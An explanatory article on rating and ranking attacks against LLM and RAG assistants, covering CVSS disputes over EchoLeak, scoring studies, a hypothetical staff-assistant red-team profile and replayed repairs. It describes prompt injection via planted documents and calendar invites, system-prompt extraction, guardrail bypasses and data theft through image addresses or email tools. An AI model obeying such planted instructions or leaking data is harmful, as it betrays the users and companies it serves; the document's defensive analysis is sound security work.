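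The user-interaction factor is also open to argument. A social-media post reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* describes the malicious email as sitting unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question that retrieves it. FIRST's definition covers cases where another user has to participate in some way, and asking a question seems to qualify. But the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything, which explains why reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw. If both raters had scored the flaw as requiring user interaction, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NIST's 6.5, so defensible ratings of the same flaw range from Medium to Critical.

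The flaw's severity score varies by website. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows 9.3, which is Microsoft's base score, and Intruder's page shows 7.5. Microsoft also published temporal values, which adjust a score for the current state of the threat. Because exploit code was unproven and an official fix existed, these values reduce Microsoft's score to 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95, or 8.1 after rounding up, which lowers the rating from Critical to High.

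The US cybersecurity agency CISA changed its assessment too. It uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which recommends how urgently to act instead of giving a number. OpenCVE's history shows that CISA first rated the technical impact "partial" on 11 June 2025. In the current record, the rating is "total" and the decision is dated 14 June.

CVSS 4.0 would make part of this disagreement easier to see. According to anpa1200's guide to the new version, it replaces the single scope decision with separate ratings for the system the attacker hits first and for any other systems affected. Microsoft and NIST would each have had to rate the impact on the assistant and on the document store separately.

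### What the same number can hide

Other Copilot flaws show how little can be learned from a score alone. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), two records from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, share a publication date and the title "Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability". One flaw scores 6.5 and the other 8.2, and the descriptions don't explain the difference. A third flaw, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), also lets an attacker disclose information by injecting commands into Copilot and scores 9.3.

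Flaws with different effects can also get the same score. Intruder lists a Copilot flaw that allows tampering, with a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, and a score of 7.5. NIST gives EchoLeak the same score for a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. A company that fears leaks should respond to these two flaws differently from one that fears false answers. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the values chosen to produce it, and a tester's report should do the same.

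The formula adds little error. FIRST doesn't explain the formula's constants or its fifteenth power, because mathematicians fitted it to experts' severity ratings of real flaws. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare 66 combinations of factor values, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US database. On average, the formula's scores differed by 0.13 points from a scale consistent with the experts' judgements, and the largest difference was 0.40. Microsoft and NIST were 1.8 points apart on EchoLeak, so the choice of values matters far more than the arithmetic. The experts judged combinations typical of ordinary software, so the study doesn't show how well the factors describe attacks on language models.

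### Do the scores tell attacks apart?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight in each of seven classes, using CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and OWASP's Risk Rating. DREAD averages ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. OWASP's Risk Rating considers technical factors as well as business harm, including damage to reputation and violations of privacy.

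Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) rated every attack. The researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning. To check the procedure, they had the models rate nine older software flaws with known scores, and the CVSS values matched completely for seven. The models' training data may have included the published scores, which weakens this check.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for each DREAD factor's ratings within each class of attack. A factor that has nearly the same rating for every attack has a coefficient close to zero and can't help rank them. For damage, the coefficient was below 10% in five of the seven classes, 10.87% for attacks that infer what was in the training data, and 13.45% for attacks that evade detection by altering a text slightly. Discoverability,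 exploitability and affected users also stayed around 10%. Reproducibility varied most, with coefficients of 17.64% for jailbreaks that use a model's internals and 21.06% for prompt injection. However, the eight prompt-injection ratings printed in the paper give only about 15%.

SSVC separated the attacks even less. It placed 47 of the 56 in its most urgent category, "immediate".

The researchers conclude that the traditional methods don't suit attacks on language models, but low variation in scores is ambiguous evidence for that. If eight attacks in a class do similar damage, a good scale should give them similar scores. The study has no independent measure of harm, so it can't show that attacks with similar scores differ in their real effects. The raters may also have contributed to the low variation. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings at first and changed some of them only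 when the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations.

CVSS discriminates better in this study than the general conclusion suggests. The eight prompt-injection attacks score between 5.9 and 9.3. Because CVSS values are categories, the researchers measured their variety by entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of attacks with a given value. A factor with one value throughout has an entropy of 0, and a factor with two values has at most 1. In the prompt-injection class, all eight attacks have the same attack vector, required privileges and loss of availability, so these factors contribute nothing. But half of the attacks need user interaction and half don't, which gives an entropy of 1, and complexity and scope each reach 0.95. Scope is also one of the two factors on which Microsoft and NIST disagreed over EchoLeak.

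The four methods often disagree about the same attack. The table gives their ratings for five attacks from the study.

| Attack | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, a family of jailbreaks | High | Medium (6.5) | High | Immediate |
| Output2Prompt, which reconstructs a prompt from a model's answers | Medium | Medium (6.8) | High | Immediate |
| Indirect instruction injection | High | Medium (5.9) | High | Immediate |
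| Retrieval poisoning | Medium | Medium (5.9) | Critical | Scheduled |
| HotFlip, which alters single characters to mislead a model | Medium | High (7.5) | Medium | Immediate |

An operator using CVSS would deal with HotFlip before retrieval poisoning, while one using OWASP's method would start with retrieval poisoning, because the two methods measure different harms. HotFlip scores high under CVSS because it is easy and corrupts the model's output. OWASP's method rates retrieval poisoning higher because of the financial and reputational damage. Neither order is wrong, but a team that switches methods between two tests can't compare the results.

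Some of the printed scores are also unreliable. Two jailbreaks are listed with a CVSS score of 7.2, but FIRST's formula gives 5.8 for the values next to them. A third is listed at 5.4 but should be 3.7. With the correct scores, all three would drop by one severity band.

A deeper problem is that the study scores attack techniques with CVSS, which was built for flaws in particular products. A jailbreak that does little harm in an assistant that recommends films may do a great deal in one that can read medical files. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, gives each threat a severity level and records which kinds of system it applies to, with RAG as a separate case. An operator needs to know first whether a threat applies, because one that can't occur in the application has no severity there.

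CVSS also doesn't capture the harm from some guardrail bypasses. If an assistant gives someone instructions for violence, nobody's data leaks or changes and the system keeps running. A strict analyst would enter "none" for confidentiality, integrity and availability and get a score of zero, however dangerous the answer is to people outside the company. The raters in the study avoided this result by assigning most jailbreaks some loss of confidentiality or integrity.

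### When a planted document becomes data theft

For retrieval abuse, a simple test can be more useful than a score. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It processes content that an attacker can influence.
- It has some way to send information out.

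Untrusted content lets the attacker give the assistant instructions, private data is what he steals, and the outgoing channel carries it to him. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such attacks between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google's NotebookLM, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The staff assistant meets the first two conditions through the salary table and the shared folder. The third is easy to overlook. An email tool meets it, but Willison points out that loading an image from the web can be enough, because the request for the image can carry stolen text in its address. A link that the user clicks can do the same. An assistant that displays external images may therefore meet all three conditions even if its developer gave it no tools.

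An operator can stop this kind of theft by removing any one of its conditions. Removing private data would defeat the purpose of most company assistants, and closing the shared folder would take away a convenient way for staff to add knowledge. Blocking outgoing channels is often the least disruptive option. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all of the reported cases, usually in this way. He is sceptical of guardrail products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

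A planted page can still do harm after the channel is blocked. If it lists a false bank account for a supplier, the company may pay a criminal even though no data has left the assistant. The three conditions don't cover reaching, because an employee who exploits a missing permission rule needs neither a planted document nor an outgoing channel. The test identifies one grave outcome of planting and doesn't rank the attack paths.

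Direct extraction can be more severe than retrieval abuse, most clearly when it leaks a credential. Suppose a developer has put the administrator password for the personnel database into the system prompt, against the OWASP advice described earlier. An employee asks the assistant for its prompt and gets the password, without anyone planting a document or the assistant sending anything outside his session. He can then read, change and delete every record in the database without using the assistant again.

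FIRST gives a stolen administrator password as an example of a high loss of confidentiality. If the database has its own access control and the employee can also alter and delete records, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high and the scope changes. The impact subscore is then 6.0, the exploitability subscore is 3.1, and the CVSS base score is 9.9. The attack that used a planted page to send out a salary scored 5.8.

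A guardrail bypass can also be worse than planting a page. A planted page that only raises the hotel limit makes the company lose some money, whereas a bypass can yield instructions that help someone injure people who may never have used the assistant. Repairing the filter later will not help those victims.

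## How are effort, reliability and severity combined in one comparison?

An operator who can make only one repair has to decide which attack path to close first. The easiest, most reliable and most damaging attacks may all be on different paths, so a tester should first record effort, reliability and severity in a profile with one row per path.

The profile below comes from an invented test of the staff assistant. All the attackers are managers, whose accounts may access average salaries but not individual ones. The tester ran 40 campaigns on each path. A campaign is ten attempts, except for planting, where it is one planted page and ten questions from colleagues that could retrieve it. Retrieval abuse again has two rows, one for reaching and one for planting.

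| Path and goal | Access needed | Preparation | Successful campaigns (95% interval) | Loss (thousand euros) | How long it keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction: the system prompt | Any account | None | 39 of 40 (87–99.9%) | 2 | 6 months |
| Guardrail bypass: one salary past the output filter | A manager's account | 3 days | 16 of 40 (25–57%) | 5 | 3 months |
| Reaching: the salary table, with its permission rule missing | Any account | None | 40 of 40 (91–100%) | 30 | 12 months |
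| Planting: a false bank account for a supplier | Permission to add files | 5 days | 40 of 40 (91–100%) | 40 | 1 month |

### Ranking without weights

One path dominates another if it is at least as bad for the operator on every measure and worse on at least one. A path is worse if it needs less access or preparation, succeeds more often, causes a larger loss or lasts longer. In this profile, reaching dominates direct extraction. The two need the same access and preparation, and their success rates are too close to tell apart, but reaching causes 15 times the loss and lasts twice as long. Reaching also dominates guardrail bypass, because it is worse on every measure. It doesn't dominate planting, which causes a larger loss per success.

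Two attack paths can be ranked without weights only if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as bad for the defender on every measure and worse on at least one. Reaching dominates direct extraction, so managers who disagree about whether effort matters more than loss will still agree that reaching is worse. If neither path dominates, their order depends on the weight given to each measure.

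If the operator restores the permission rule at once, reaching becomes infeasible, and none of the three remaining paths dominates another. Direct extraction is easier and more reliable than bypass but does less damage, while planting does the most damage but takes the most preparation. To rank the three, the operator has to decide how much weight to give effort, reliability and severity.

### Expected loss

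Expected loss puts the measures on a single scale by estimating what an average attacker would cost the company:

expected loss = A × S × L

A is the chance that the attacker has the access the path requires, S is the chance of at least one success within the budget, and L is the loss if the attack succeeds. The earlier best-of-k formula gives S = 1 − (1 − p)^10 for ten independent tries. The table gives the results in thousands of euros, first for a company where every attacker can add files and then for one where only 2% can.

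| Path | p | S | L | Expected loss, all can add files | Expected loss, 2% can add files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | 0.30 | 0.972 | 2 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Guardrail bypass | 0.05 | 0.401 | 5 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Planting | 0.40 | 0.994 | 40 | 39.8 | 0.80 |

With an open shared folder, planting scores about 20 times as high as either of the other paths. If the company lets only a few people add files, planting drops from first place to last, although a planted document works as well as before. Planting ranks first whenever more than about 5% of attackers can write to the knowledge base (2.01 / 39.8 = 0.05). Published success rates for planted documents normally leave this share out, so they can't settle the ranking.

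The same arithmetic helps in choosing a repair. Halving the success rate per question from 0.40 to 0.20 would lower the expected loss from planting by only 10%, from 39.8 to 35.7, because the page could still succeed on any of ten questions. Restricting the folder would lower that loss by 98%. For bypass, where each try rarely works, halving the success rate would lower the expected loss by 44%, from 2.01 to 1.12.

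As shown earlier, the formula overstates S when goals differ in difficulty, so a tester who has run whole campaigns should use the measured share that succeeded instead. The formula also counts the loss only once per campaign. This is appropriate for a system prompt, because a second copy is worth nothing to the attacker. But the planted page would produce an average of four false answers in ten questions, and if each led to a separate wrong payment, the expected loss would be 10 × 0.40 × 40 = 160.

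Effort enters the calculation only through the budget, but the same number of tries can take different amounts of work. Ten requests for the system prompt take minutes, while the planted page took five days to prepare. Persistence enters only through the number of questions. If colleagues ask about the supplier ten times a month, a page that stays up for three months gets 30 exposures. The profile should therefore stay next to the expected loss, so that readers can see what went into that figure.

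### When the losses are guesses

Nobody knows in advance how large the loss from a leaked salary will be, so the tester can ask the people responsible for a range instead of a single figure, and then check whether the order holds throughout it. Suppose the loss is 1 to 4 for direct extraction, 2 to 20 for bypass, and 10 to 100 for planting. With the open folder, the expected losses are 1.0 to 3.9, 0.8 to 8.0 and 9.9 to 99. Planting ranks first even if its loss is at the bottom of its range and the others are at the top. The expected losses for direct extraction and bypass overlap, so the tester shouldn't rank one of these two above the other.

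Even with the original losses, the test was too small to separate those two. The interval for bypass runs from 25% to 57%, which gives an expected loss between 1.2 and 2.8, a range far wider than the difference between 1.94 and 2.01.

The source of each estimate also matters. According to a critique in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), the designers of one risk-weighted framework should explain where its weights came from and who would revise them, and should call them illustrative unless they came from a defensible risk assessment. The critique adds that the evaluation is circular if the designers derive the "ideal" result from the same weights as the score. A good match would then show only that the framework follows its own weights, not how much harm an organisation would suffer.

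### Why ratings from 1 to 5 shouldn't be multiplied

Many teams avoid estimating losses in money by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. This can misrank attacks, because the ratings only put the levels in order and don't measure the distance between them. Suppose one attack has likelihood 2 and impact 5, and another has likelihood 4 and impact 3. The products are 10 and 12, so the second ranks higher. But if impact 3 means a loss of 10,000 euros and impact 5 means a million, the first is probably far worse.

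Expected loss avoids this problem because probabilities and amounts in euros are quantities whose sizes can be compared. A loss of 40,000 euros is 20 times a loss of 2,000 euros, even if both estimates are uncertain. Dominance also avoids it because it uses only the order of the levels. A team that has only ratings can still look for dominance, but if it finds none, it should leave the ratings uncombined.

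OWASP similarly warns users of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a method for rating flaws in AI agents, not to average scores across findings. It also advises them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. However, AIVSS uses the same kind of arithmetic to calculate each score, adding up ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplying the sum by other numbers.

### Attackers who choose their path

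An average over attack paths assumes that attackers pick one at random. With the open folder, the average expected loss of the three paths is 14.6, but an attacker who chooses the most damaging path costs the company 39.8. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, builds this choice into a definition. The risk of an attack is its success probability times its severity, and a model's robustness is

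1 − the highest risk of any attack,

with risk scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a loss of 40 counts as a severity of 1, the assistant's robustness is 1 − 0.994 = 0.006. The figure would stay the same if the operator completely stopped direct extraction and bypass, so a worst-case measure should accompany the individual rows rather than replace them.

Attackers can also choose a different method for each goal, and Maloyan proves that this is at least as effective as using the best single method. For example, if one method obtains salary rows 1 to 4 out of ten and another obtains rows 4 to 7, each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who picks the right method for each row gets 70%. A tester who reports only the best method's success rate would miss this difference.

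*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, rates each risk by the attack path most likely to succeed under realistic conditions. This works when all the paths lead to the same harm. When the harms differ, the most likely path may not be the most damaging, as with planting after the company has restricted the folder. The company may want two figures for planting: 0.80 for the average attacker, which helps to set a budget, and 39.8 for an attacker who has write access, which shows whether the company could bear the loss.

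Attackers may also change paths after a repair. If the operator removes everything sensitive from the system prompt, the expected loss from direct extraction drops to zero. But a manager who would have attacked the prompt may now try the output filter, and the expected loss from that manager rises from 1.94 to 2.01. Some attackers who wanted only the prompt will give up. The tester can't tell from the old profile how many will switch, and a repair can also change the success rates on other paths, so the tester should measure every row again after each repair.

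### How published methods compare

Ward and Harguess applied OWASP's Risk Rating to a RAG system like the staff assistant. For each of two risks, they multiplied a likelihood factor by an impact factor, before and after proposed controls.

| Risk | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.5 × 3 = 19.5 | 4.63 × 2.25 = 10.41 |
| Poisoning | 6.63 × 3 = 19.88 | 4.63 × 1.5 = 6.94 |

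Before the controls, poisoning ranks slightly higher than disclosure. OWASP's method averages eight likelihood ratings, so one extra point on a single rating would account for the whole difference. After the controls, disclosure ranks higher, because Ward and Harguess expected the controls to reduce the impact of poisoning more. These scores are all judgements, and they leave attacking a system with and without the controls to future work. Their disclosure score also combines direct extraction with other ways of obtaining data, so an operator can't tell from it whether to fix the prompt or the permissions.

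AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 severity score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 2026. If B is the CVSS score, the score before any reduction for defences is

B + (10 − B) × f,

where f combines ten ratings, for features such as autonomy, tools and memory, with a multiplier for how mature the known exploits are. Suppose the ratings add up to 3 out of 10 and a working demonstration exists, which has a multiplier of 0.97. Then f = 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.291, and a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 rises to 7.2, from Medium to High.

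Many of the ten ratings describe the assistant rather than the attack. If f is the same for all three paths, the formula becomes (1 − f) × B + 10f, which keeps the paths in their CVSS order and only narrows the gaps between them. Scores of 4.0 and 6.0 would become 5.7 and 7.2. OWASP notes that the adjustment can reorder findings, but it reorders paths on one assistant only if their ratings, exploit multipliers or reductions for defences differ. The formula also doesn't include a measured success rate. The exploit multiplier is 1 for flaws attackers are already exploiting, 0.97 for demonstrated ones and 0.5 for theoretical ones, so a demonstrated attack gets 0.97 whether it works every time or once in a thousand tries.

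*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) estimates likelihood from recorded incidents. It sorts entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, into 29 kinds of vulnerability. It scores each kind's likelihood from 0 to 5 based on how often it occurred, and its impact from 1 to 5 based on judgement. The paper reports sorting more than 1,200 incidents, but its printed counts add up to 624.

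For a general-purpose public chatbot, their score is

0.35 × U + 0.4375, where U = 1 − e^(−0.12 × likelihood × impact).

The constant 0.4375 comes from five ratings of the chatbot's operating setting, such as how much regulation applies. Because of this constant, a vulnerability with no recorded incidents still scores 0.438, and the highest score for any of the 29 vulnerabilities is only 0.770. The curve flattens as likelihood times impact rises, which makes the gravest combinations stand out less, although the researchers intended the opposite. U increases by 0.25 when the product rises from 5 to 10, but by only 0.04 when it rises from 20 to 25.

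CORTEX gives prompt injection, poisoning of training data and leakage of personal data the same score, 0.756, so an operator can't use it to choose between them. Muhammad and colleagues also vary the inputs at random to show how uncertain a score is, but they vary likelihood and impact by only 10% either way. In the staff assistant, planting would still rank first after a 10% change in any input, but varying the share of attackers with write access changed planting's expected loss by a factor of 50.

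OWASP's 2026 Top 10 also draws on incidents. The project collected 7,714, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify, according to Cyber Security News. The practitioners' vote put prompt injection first despite its low incident count. Invicti quotes the project's leaders as saying they learned more where the vote and the incident data disagreed than where they agreed. Incident counts aren't enough to establish which ranking is right, because they omit attacks that nobody noticed and don't show how many systems were exposed. The collection also mixes vulnerability records with reports of actual harm.

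None of these methods appears to have been shown to predict later incidents or losses. CORTEX and the Top 10 use incidents as an input, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. A proper test would score a set of assistants now and check years later whether those with high scores had more incidents or greater losses. Nobody has validated expected loss for RAG assistants this way either. Its advantage is that each factor can be checked: a tester can measure S, the operator can count the accounts with write access, and the finance department can compare L with past losses.

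### What a report must state

Another team can compare its results with a published profile only if it knows how the tester obtained them. For each path, a report should give at least:

- the attacker's goal, the rule for judging success and the judge's error rates, if known
- the date, the model and retriever versions, and the guardrails and permission rules in force
- the access the attacker had, and the assumed share of attackers who have it
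- the preparation time and the number of attempts or exposures allowed per goal
- the number of goals and the successes on each, with one-shot and within-budget rates and their intervals
- the loss as a range, with its unit, who estimated it, and whether repeated successes add to it
- how long the attack keeps working, and what would end it
- the inputs to any combined score, and the values at which the ranking would change

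For the planted page, the last item could simply be that planting ranks first if more than 5% of attackers can add files. A company that knows who can write to its knowledge base can then work out its own ranking without repeating the test.

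## When an attack succeeds, which part of the application failed?

An operator can learn from a profile of the attack paths that planted documents are the most damaging threat, but still not know what to repair. If a planted page causes the staff assistant to email a salary out of the company, the operator could vet the shared folder, rewrite the system prompt or restrict the email tool. A tester can try each change on a copy of the assistant and rerun the attack to see which ones would have stopped it.

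### Three classes of failure, defined by their repair

In a prompt-design failure, the operator could have stopped the attack by changing what the application relies on its instructions to do, such as by taking a password out of the system prompt or moving a rule about who may see salaries from the prompt into code. Fixing a retrieval-trust failure means changing what enters the model's context, for instance by restoring a lost permission or answering expense questions only from a folder that the finance department controls. Fixing an output-handling failure means changing how the application releases, displays or acts on an answer. For example, the application might refuse to load images from outside addresses or ask the user before it sends an email.

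The definitions refer to repairs because testers can learn little about the fault from where harmful text appears. The generator writes every leaked salary and every false hotel limit, so a tester who blamed the component that produced the text would blame the generator every time.

Some attacks succeed whichever of these repairs the operator makes. A model may answer a request it was trained to refuse, or a classifier may examine an answer and wrongly pass it. The remedy for these model and guardrail faults is to retrain or replace the model or the filter. For example, no repair to retrieval would have removed the dangerous details that An and colleagues' models added from their own training data.

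An attack counts as a model fault only if none of the other three repairs would have stopped it. Without this limit, almost any successful attack would count, because a perfect model would ignore every planted instruction and keep every secret. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes supporting advice from the leaders of OWASP's project: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They recommend building the application so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

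Which part failed also depends on whether a check was missing or mistaken. If the application sends emails without any check, output handling failed. If a classifier checked the email and labeled it harmless, the guardrail failed.

### How the classes map to OWASP's list and MITRE's catalogue

Developers usually file a finding under a published category. OWASP's 2025 list has entries close to each of the three classes, including system prompt leakage, vector weaknesses and excessive agency. Trend Micro summarises excessive agency as the risk of giving a model too much autonomy or access. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers answers that an application passes to other software without enough checking.

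MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of fault that lead to security flaws. *CWE-1427* describes applications that build prompts in which the model can't distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. *CWE-1426* describes applications that don't properly validate a model's output.

| Class | Example of a repair | OWASP's 2025 list | MITRE's catalogue |
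|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-design failure | Take a password out of the system prompt | System prompt leakage (LLM07), part of prompt injection (LLM01) | CWE-1427 |
| Retrieval-trust failure | Enforce permissions, vet new files | Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM08), data and model poisoning (LLM04) | General entries, such as those on missing authorisation |
| Output-handling failure | Block images from outside addresses | Improper output handling (LLM05), excessive agency (LLM06) | CWE-116 for unescaped output, CWE-94 for output that runs as code |
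| Model or guardrail fault | Replace the model or the filter | Part of prompt injection (LLM01) | No clear match |

The output row omits CWE-1426, although its description fits, because MITRE discourages analysts from using it for real flaws. MITRE says that people often misinterpret the entry and that prompt injection is an attack that works against many weaknesses. It recommends the two older entries in the table where they fit, and CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection. The CWE-77 recommendation predates CWE-1427, a more specific kind of CWE-77 that MITRE added one version later.

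Analysts seem to follow the advice. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 flaws under CWE-1427, and GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three under CWE-1426. We can't tell from these counts which fault is more common, since analysts may have filed other output failures under older entries.

MITRE warns that the root cause may be a weakness other than CWE-1427 if the application trusted a third-party source it shouldn't have, as in indirect prompt injection, or if the attacker used a jailbreak. The first case is a retrieval-trust failure and the second is a model fault. A tester who files every successful injection under CWE-1427 would therefore send many of them to whoever writes the prompts, including some that person can't fix.

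In one of MITRE's examples, a user gets an assistant to reveal a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE's corrected version adds instructions to refuse such requests, which MITRE claims significantly reduces the risk. However, similar instructions offered little protection in extraction tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Serpa and colleagues. MITRE also suggests a more dependable repair, keeping secrets out of the system prompt, as OWASP advises.

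OWASP's 2026 edition also separates attack paths from causes. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), it arranges the ten risks in three layers. The outer layer contains entry points, such as prompt injection and poisoning. The middle layer contains hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, output handling and excessive agency, and the innermost contains final harms, such as disclosure and misinformation. The middle-layer risks closely match the three failure classes. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in that edition, but its rank doesn't show how urgent it is in a particular application. An assistant with an unrestricted email tool may need its output handling fixed before anything else.

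### Why the attack path doesn't reveal the cause

Each attack path can expose any of the three failures. Consider three pages that an employee might plant in the shared folder:

- One gives a false hotel limit. The assistant should have taken expense rules only from the finance department, so this is a retrieval-trust failure.
- Another contains instructions that make the assistant show colleagues the database password in its system prompt. The planted page caused the leak, but the password should never have been in the prompt. Removing it would repair the prompt design and leave nothing to steal.
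- A third makes the assistant display an image whose web address carries text from the conversation to the attacker. Blocking outside images, a repair to output handling, would stop the theft even if the page stayed in the folder.

Successful guardrail bypasses can also result from failures in different parts of the application. Suppose a manager gets an individual salary past the output filter. This is a retrieval-trust failure, because supplying only averages to the generator would have prevented it. The filter itself may have been working correctly. If it would have caught the salary but the application displayed the answer word by word before the check finished, the operator could also have prevented the leak by holding the answer back until then.

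Published examples can also blur the distinction. In one of OWASP's scenarios for improper output handling, a web application displays a model's answer without sanitising it, and an attacker's script runs in the victim's browser. OWASP says insufficient validation of prompts enabled the attack. Both faults are real, and fixing either might have stopped it. In another scenario, a summarising tool reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends private data to an attacker's server without any check. OWASP lists that attack under output handling, although it began with an untrusted page.

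### Recording and replaying a successful attack

To trace a successful attack, the tester needs a record of every stage. It should include the user's account and question, the candidate passages with their scores and permissions, the passages left after reranking, the exact prompt, the generator's raw answer, each guardrail's verdict, and what the application displayed or did. It should also include the versions of the model, the index and the system prompt. Because this record can contain sensitive data such as salaries, it needs its own access rules.

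The log shows how far an attack got. Suppose the tester runs the planted-page attack 100 times. The retriever returns the page in 90 runs, and the reranker keeps it in 80. The generator writes a salary into an email in 66 runs, and 60 emails arrive in the attacker's mailbox. The log shows that the page reached the prompt in every successful run. It can't show whether a differently worded system prompt would have stopped the generator from following the page's instructions, because the tester didn't try one.

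Controlled replay answers that question. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the whole assistant, including the planted page, the victim's permissions and the model's settings.
2. Choose one repair for each class that the operator could really deploy, and check with ordinary questions that the assistant still works. A "repair" that blocks every answer would stop every attack too.
3. Run the attack many times with nothing repaired, then with each repair alone, then with every combination.
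4. Start each run in a new session, use the same rule for success throughout, and mix the order of the settings. Otherwise a change that the model's provider makes halfway through could look like the effect of a repair.

Three repairs give eight settings, including one with nothing repaired. The tester has to rerun the unrepaired setting too, rather than use the original incident as the baseline. People investigate an incident because the attack succeeded, but the same attack might work only half the time. MITRE likewise advises testers to repeat each test case several times.

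The planted page must also stay in place during every run, unless removing it is the repair being tested. The attack must stay the same, so replay shows only which repair would have stopped this attack. An attacker who learned of the repair might find a way around it.

### A worked example with three repairs

In a hypothetical test, a personnel officer asks the staff assistant about pay grades. The retriever returns the salary table and a planted page, and the assistant emails a salary to the attacker's test mailbox. The tester tries three repairs. The prompt repair (P) marks retrieved text as reference material and tells the generator not to follow instructions in it. The retrieval repair (R) makes the assistant answer pay questions only from folders the personnel department controls. The output repair (O) stops the email tool from sending to outside addresses unless the user confirms.

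| Repaired | Attack success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| P | 0.45 |
| R | 0.05 |
| O | 0.10 |
| P and R | 0.04 |
| P and O | 0.08 |
| R and O | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.01 |

The three repairs together lower the success rate by 0.59. R alone lowers it by 0.55, O alone by 0.50 and P alone by 0.15. These separate reductions add up to 1.20, about twice the combined reduction, because R and O mostly stop the same runs. The theft works only if the planted page enters the context and the email leaves the company, so an operator can prevent most thefts at either point.

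Because of that overlap, nobody can attribute this attack to a single cause. Fixing either the open retrieval or the unrestricted email tool would usually have made it fail. An operator who repaired retrieval first would conclude that output handling hardly mattered, because adding O afterwards lowers the rate only from 0.05 to 0.01. An operator who started with the email tool would conclude the same about retrieval.

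The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, gives equal weight to every order of repairs. The tester lists every order in which the operator could make the repairs, notes how much each repair lowers the rate when it is made, and averages the reductions for each repair.

| Order | Reduction from P | Reduction from R | Reduction from O |
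|---|---|---|---|
| P, R, O | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| P, O, R | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| R, P, O | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| R, O, P | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| O, P, R | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| O, R, P | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | **0.055** | **0.290** | **0.245** |

In the first row, P lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.45, R lowers it to 0.04, and O lowers it to 0.01. The reductions in each row add up to 0.59, and so do the average reductions. On average, retrieval trust accounts for about 49% of the reduction, output handling for 42% and prompt design for 9%.

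These shares summarise the test but are a poor guide to choosing the next repair. An operator who can make only one repair should compare the single-repair rates, 0.05 for R and 0.10 for O, and the cost of each repair. If R is already in place, the operator should instead compare the further reductions of 0.04 from O and 0.01 from P. The shares also apply only to this attack. If the planted page instead gave a false hotel limit, restricting the email tool would have no effect, so its share would be zero.

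The remaining 0.01 is the share of attempts that still succeed after all three repairs. These may succeed because the officer confirmed an email without reading it, or because a document in a trusted folder had picked up the planted text. The tester should read the logs of those runs before calling them model faults. If the operator could also switch to another model, the tester can treat that as a fourth repair, which doubles the number of settings to 16.

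The number of runs limits how precisely the tester can measure each part's share of the responsibility. With 200 independent runs in each of the eight settings, R's share exceeds O's by 0.045, plus or minus about 0.035. Those runs are just enough to show that R's share is larger, but 100 per setting would be too few. Even 200 are too few to detect much smaller differences. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 0.05 with R and 0.04 with both P and R, the tester would need about 6,700 runs in each of those two settings.

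### Two flaws disclosed in January 2026

The classes can also organise what is publicly known about real flaws. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described an attack on Google's Gemini assistant in which the attacker wrote instructions into the description of a calendar invitation. When the recipient later asked Gemini about their schedule, it followed the instructions, summarised private meetings and put the summary in a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many companies' set-ups. Google has since fixed the flaw.

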